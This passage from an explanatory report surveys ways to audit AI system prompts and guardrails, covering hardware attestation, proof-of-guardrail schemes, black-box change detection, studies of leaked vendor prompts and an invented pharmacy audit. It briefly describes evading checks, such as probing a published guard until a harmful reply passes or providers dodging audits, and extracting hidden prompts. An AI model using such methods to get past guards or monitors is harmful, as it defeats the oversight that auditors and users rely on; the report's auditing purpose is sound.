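| Black-box testing | No | No | Weak evidence | Only if the tester can also change the prompt |

The pharmacy could mislead an auditor even with proof that a text existed. It could lodge salted digests of a strict medicines rule and a lax one on the same day, then later reveal whichever suited it. The auditor therefore needs the full list of digests the pharmacy lodged, or a log record that links one of them to the request.

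### Attestation by hardware

A signed log entry is still the pharmacy's own statement. Hardware attestation replaces part of that statement with one signed by the processor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency runs its software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes the code and settings in that area and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement includes a fresh random number from the auditor, so the agency can't reuse an old statement.

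The agency also signs a manifest when it adopts its policy. The manifest lists the digests of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and a public log stores it so that the agency can't quietly change it afterwards. For each application, the protected software signs a bundle with the digests of the applicant's file, the model's input and its output. An auditor can then check five things:

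- The processor's signature is genuine.
- The environment held the approved model, rubric and prompt.
- Nobody has changed the output since the model produced it.
- The file behind the assessment is the one the applicant submitted.
- The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute.

The applicants never see the rubric. But a bad rubric applied consistently would pass all five checks, and Bicakci stresses that attestation doesn't show that an assessment was fair or correct. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the manifest, so an independent body would be a better custodian. The paper gives no measurements. One step, stripping hidden text from applications, runs outside the protected area, where an intruder could tamper with the software.

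*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer publishes a guard's code and runs it in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. Each user can get a signed statement that a reply went through that guard. The researchers altered the guard's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Running in the protected environment made replies and guard checks 25% to 38% slower, and each statement took another tenth of a second. The computer cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

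In one test by Jin and colleagues, the guard, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so a harmful reply can carry a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also test harmful replies against the published guard until one gets through. They therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

Their proof leaves out the developer's private prompt, which the software loads after the processor has taken its hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature that covers the system prompt, input, model and output together. The prompt's owner publishes a commitment, such as a salted digest, and an auditor compares the signed hash with it. The auditor could then confirm that version 8 of the medicines rule was in the prompt for a particular reply. *AEX* (2026) explains that plain attestation identifies only the code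 or environment that is running, so the application has to add the link to a particular exchange.

Test results can have the same protection. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protected environment that runs safety tests and attests to the results. The developer and the auditor each check the environment first, then the developer sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. A regulator would no longer have to rely on the pharmacy's word that a configuration had passed.

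Most of this depends on controlling the computer that runs the model, but the pharmacy rents its main model. It could therefore attest to the text it sent to the provider but not to what the provider did with it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits of providers. The provider publishes a digest of its model and returns, with every reply, a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next words. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, and identifies itself and demands a proof only after receiving the reply. By then the provider can't change its model or its scores to suit the audit.

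*FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose keys, firmware and resistance to eavesdropping must all be sound. Attestation also requires particular chips. A zero-knowledge proof avoids trusting the manufacturer by proving mathematically that a computation took place, without revealing its private inputs. But in the most efficient full system the paper cites, generating the proof took 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the prompt. Such proofs also apply to a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, which can diverge from the real arithmetic on long texts. For a company that wants evidence about every reply, attestation is more practical for now.

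### Testing from outside

Someone with no access to files or hardware can still send questions and study the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to notice that a model has changed. A model gives every possible next token a score and chooses among the highest. If two tokens lead and their scores differ by δ, then at temperature τ the model chooses the higher one with probability

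1 / (1 + e^(−δ/τ)).

Suppose two possible next tokens are tied, and a small change to the model moves their scores apart by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 50% to 50.5%, a difference that takes tens of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%, which a few dozen samples can detect. If the scores had started a full point apart, the model at this lower temperature would have given the same answer before and after the change.

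The method therefore needs inputs for which the model's top answers are almost equally likely. To find them, the software sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most commercial services this search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The software later resends the inputs it kept and compares the answers. Chauvin and colleagues ran the method on 131 services from 34 providers, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method with the same access.

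The test can't tell whether a detected change came from new weights, a new system prompt, different chips or a request sent to the wrong server. The pharmacy could use it as a more sensitive version of its morning probes of the rented model. A customer couldn't use it on the pharmacy's assistant, because she can't set the temperature and the date in the prompt could break the ties from one day to the next.

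Outside monitoring of language model services seems worthwhile. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. According to the paper, third parties don't monitor most such services. Its own method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which only 23% of the reachable services on the OpenRouter marketplace returned.

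An auditor with an authentic copy of a model can test whether a service is running that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the service's answers with those of the copy on the auditor's own computer. The test questions look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot them and switch to the genuine model. Because the auditor needs the weights, the test can't be used on models that a developer keeps private.

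For system prompts, *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a method called Prompt Detective. The auditor asks the same questions several times, both of the live service and of the same model running the prompt the company claims to use. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists in each group and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the replies between the groups many times, measuring the similarity again after each shuffle. If the real groups are less similar than almost all the shuffled ones, the prompts are probably different.

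Black-box testing is better at refuting a company's claim than at confirming it, because the prompts may differ even if the test finds no difference. If the pharmacy had a secret rule that affected 1 question in 1,000, a test of 300 randomly chosen questions would have only a 26% chance of including an affected question.

### What published prompts contain

Companies did not choose to publish most of the system prompts that outsiders can read. In June and July 2026, Patsakis and colleagues gathered 407 prompts from 62 vendors, using four volunteer-maintained collections. Only 31 were official, all published by Anthropic between July 2024 and May 2026. Volunteers had extracted or reconstructed the other 376, and the researchers couldn't verify that these texts were genuine, complete or correctly dated. After allowing for near-duplicates, the 407 prompts amounted to 370 distinct documents.

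A simple program sorted each paragraph into a category by its vocabulary.

| Category | Share of words |
| --- | --- |
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Format and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Defence against planted instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

A second program checked 48 of the sorted paragraphs, six from each category, and found that 35 (73%) had been sorted correctly, including four of the six for tools and four of the six for safety. No independent human readers checked them, so the table is a rough guide. The gap between tools and safety is still probably too wide to be an artefact. There is a similar gap among the 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER", of which 639 were about tool use and 56 about harmful content.

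The survey also flagged prompts with instructions that might conflict. In 286 files (70%), the prompt called for both brevity and thoroughness. In 116, it combined a ban on lists with a demand for lists, tables or similar formatting, and in 85 it included language both for and against asking the user questions. Some files fell into more than one group. A flag doesn't prove a contradiction, since a prompt can sensibly ask for short chat replies and long reports.

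Five of Anthropic's official prompts had leaked counterparts for the same model.

| Model | Words in official text | Words in leaked text | Share of official text found word for word in the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
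| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

On average, 34.5% of the words in the official texts were about safety and 17.1% about tools. In the leaked ones, 8.9% were about safety and 57.2% about tools. If the leaks are accurate, someone who reads only the published prompt sees about 15% of the words the model receives and gets a misleading idea of what the rest is about. But the leaks are unverified, and their overlap with the official text doesn't authenticate the other 17,000 words, because anyone could have pasted the published part into a made-up prompt.

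Version histories have the same problem. The official Sonnet prompts changed by an average of 1,319 words per release and the Opus prompts by 1,424, counting words added plus words removed. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049. The tool instructions might change that much, or the people who extracted the prompts might have captured more some times than others. Patsakis and colleagues advise against treating leaked series as production histories.

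No other dated archive like Anthropic's was found in the four collections. xAI's own repository for Grok's prompts appeared to be out of date in May 2026, so an auditor can't assume that its latest file is the one Grok receives.

### Whether to publish

When a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can notice a bad rule or an unexplained change, as Grok's users did in February 2025. Researchers can also rerun the prompts on the same model, where the developer permits that, and compare one company's rules with another's.

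Secrecy is easiest to defend when people could profit from knowing the rule. Bicakci argues that applicants who knew a funding agency's rubric would write for the model instead of improving their research. Similarly, knowing a filter's word list would help someone get around the filter, and a prompt may contain business secrets or details of an organisation's internal systems. But hundreds of prompts have already leaked. Patsakis and colleagues found some defence against planted instructions at 35 of 62 vendors, and most of those relied only on telling the model not to reveal its prompt. A company should assume that a determined user can get its prompt, and leave out anything that would be dangerous to reveal.

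The pharmacy could publish its medicines rule, since customers gain little by knowing that the assistant won't discuss doses. It should keep the input filter's threshold and test cases private, but it can publish salted digests of them and show the contents to an auditor.

### Prompt Commons for public bodies

The argument for openness is stronger when a public body writes the rules. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* proposes a shared, versioned repository called Prompt Commons. Each entry records who wrote the prompt, the area it is for, the value it is meant to promote, who may read it and how it has changed. A repository can run under one of three sets of rules:

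- **Open:** any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content.
- **Curated:** a maintainer reviews each prompt, and each release must cover a minimum range of groups and areas.
- **Veto-enabled:** chosen community organisations can also block a prompt until a review with a deadline has settled their objection.

A city could name a particular prompt release in its contract with a supplier. Without such a term, the supplier may control the prompts while the city is responsible for the results and has no audit trail. Sensitive prompts could stay private while their authorship and change history are made public.

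The pilot in a large North American city collected 443 prompts from residents and organisations, which the project expanded to 3,317 with paraphrases and variations. A model then chose between priorities in 50 short cases about street space. It recommended a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the repository. Twelve raters scored how acceptable the results were to their groups, giving an average of 4.35 out of 7 for the single author's prompt and 5.48 for the veto-enabled collection.

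This is reasonable evidence that who writes the prompts affects a model's advice, but only for one model and one kind of question. The paper acknowledges that more compromise isn't necessarily better policy. Harmful outputs also took less time to fix under stricter rules (5.6 hours with vetoes, 30.5 in the open repository), but the incidents were synthetic and the times depended on the project's own assumptions about how staff would work.

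### European and American rules

Under the EU AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Akhtyamov reports that, after the 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the Act, the duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Akhtyamov also matches the Act's relevant articles to records that a lender could show an examiner.

| Provision | Subject | Evidence Akhtyamov proposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
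| Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | Which later changes count as substantial modifications | A list of the possible edits and the test each must pass, written before the first assessment |
| Article 12 | Record-keeping | An append-only log of accepted and rejected changes |
| Article 17 | Quality management, including control of changes | Records of rejected changes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after release | Error rates over time |

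Akhtyamov calls this a design argument rather than legal advice, and no supervisor has reviewed it. A hash chain is one way to keep a trustworthy log, but the Act does not require one.

Under Article 3(23), a prompt edit is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Correcting a comma in the prompt of a lender's assistant would probably not count. Adding an instruction to consider the applicant's neighbourhood might, since it could introduce discrimination that the provider never assessed. Rewriting the prompt so that an assistant that summarised applications now recommends whom to reject looks like a change of purpose. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that such an edit can happen without anyone recording a model change, and they would put the prompt's digest in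 the bank's model inventory and in each validation record.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Akhtyamov argues that software which can choose only from a fixed list of edits, under a fixed test, would qualify. That is plausible for a threshold that can take seven values, but much less clear for free text, because nobody can list every sentence an engineer or a language model might write. It is also debatable whether a system "learns" when a person edits its prompt.

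On 17 April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk. According to Akhtyamov, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies plan to ask the public for information about both. Other laws still apply to a bank that uses a language model, but Akhtyamov found no US supervisory template for controlling changes to an AI agent.

### An audit of the pharmacy

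Suppose the customer who asked about order 4471 complains to a consumer regulator. She received only the fixed referral to the pharmacist and never learned where her order was. The pharmacy replies that an approved safety policy replaced the assistant's answer. With her consent, the auditor asks for:

- the manifest stored under H and every file it lists;
- the chief pharmacist's signature on H, with the approval record and test results;
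- the log for 14 September, and the digests and record counts that the pharmacy lodged each hour with a timestamping service;
- the stored texts of her chat, including the draft that the filter replaced;
- access to the filter's model, with the recorded settings.

The auditor also sends the assistant 60 messages as an ordinary customer, saves the replies, and only then asks the pharmacy for its records of these exchanges. If the pharmacy failed to log a random 5% of its chats, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 was missing.

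The results below are invented.

| Claim | Check and result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy existed | The policy's digest matches h6 in the manifest, and the manifest's digest matches one timestamped on 1 September | This exact policy existed by 1 September |
| The pharmacist approved it | The signature on H is valid, and the test results are for H | Someone with her key approved this configuration; she may not have read it closely |
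| It was live for this request | The log matches the digest lodged at 11:00, and all 60 test chats appear with the right replies | The pharmacy recorded H for her request by 11:00 and hasn't changed the entry since; the log is probably close to complete |
| It caused the referral | The filter blocks the stored draft in 50 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 50 without sentence D3 of the policy | Sentence D3 causes the filter to block this draft, provided the filter's model hasn't changed since September |

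Her chat took place at 10:32, and for the next 28 minutes the pharmacy could have rewritten the record undetected. It had little reason to, since she didn't complain until three weeks later. The server could still have written H while using another policy. Attestation of the filter would have made that much harder, and the auditor could recommend it if the stakes justified the cost.

The draft had two sentences, one giving the delivery date and one about taking two tablets. Only the second broke the policy, but the pharmacy's software replaces the whole reply if the filter flags any part of it. The pharmacy's account of the referral is therefore well supported, but the policy didn't require it to withhold the delivery date. The auditor can recommend that the software keep the order information and add the referral below it. This would be a new configuration with its own tests and signature.
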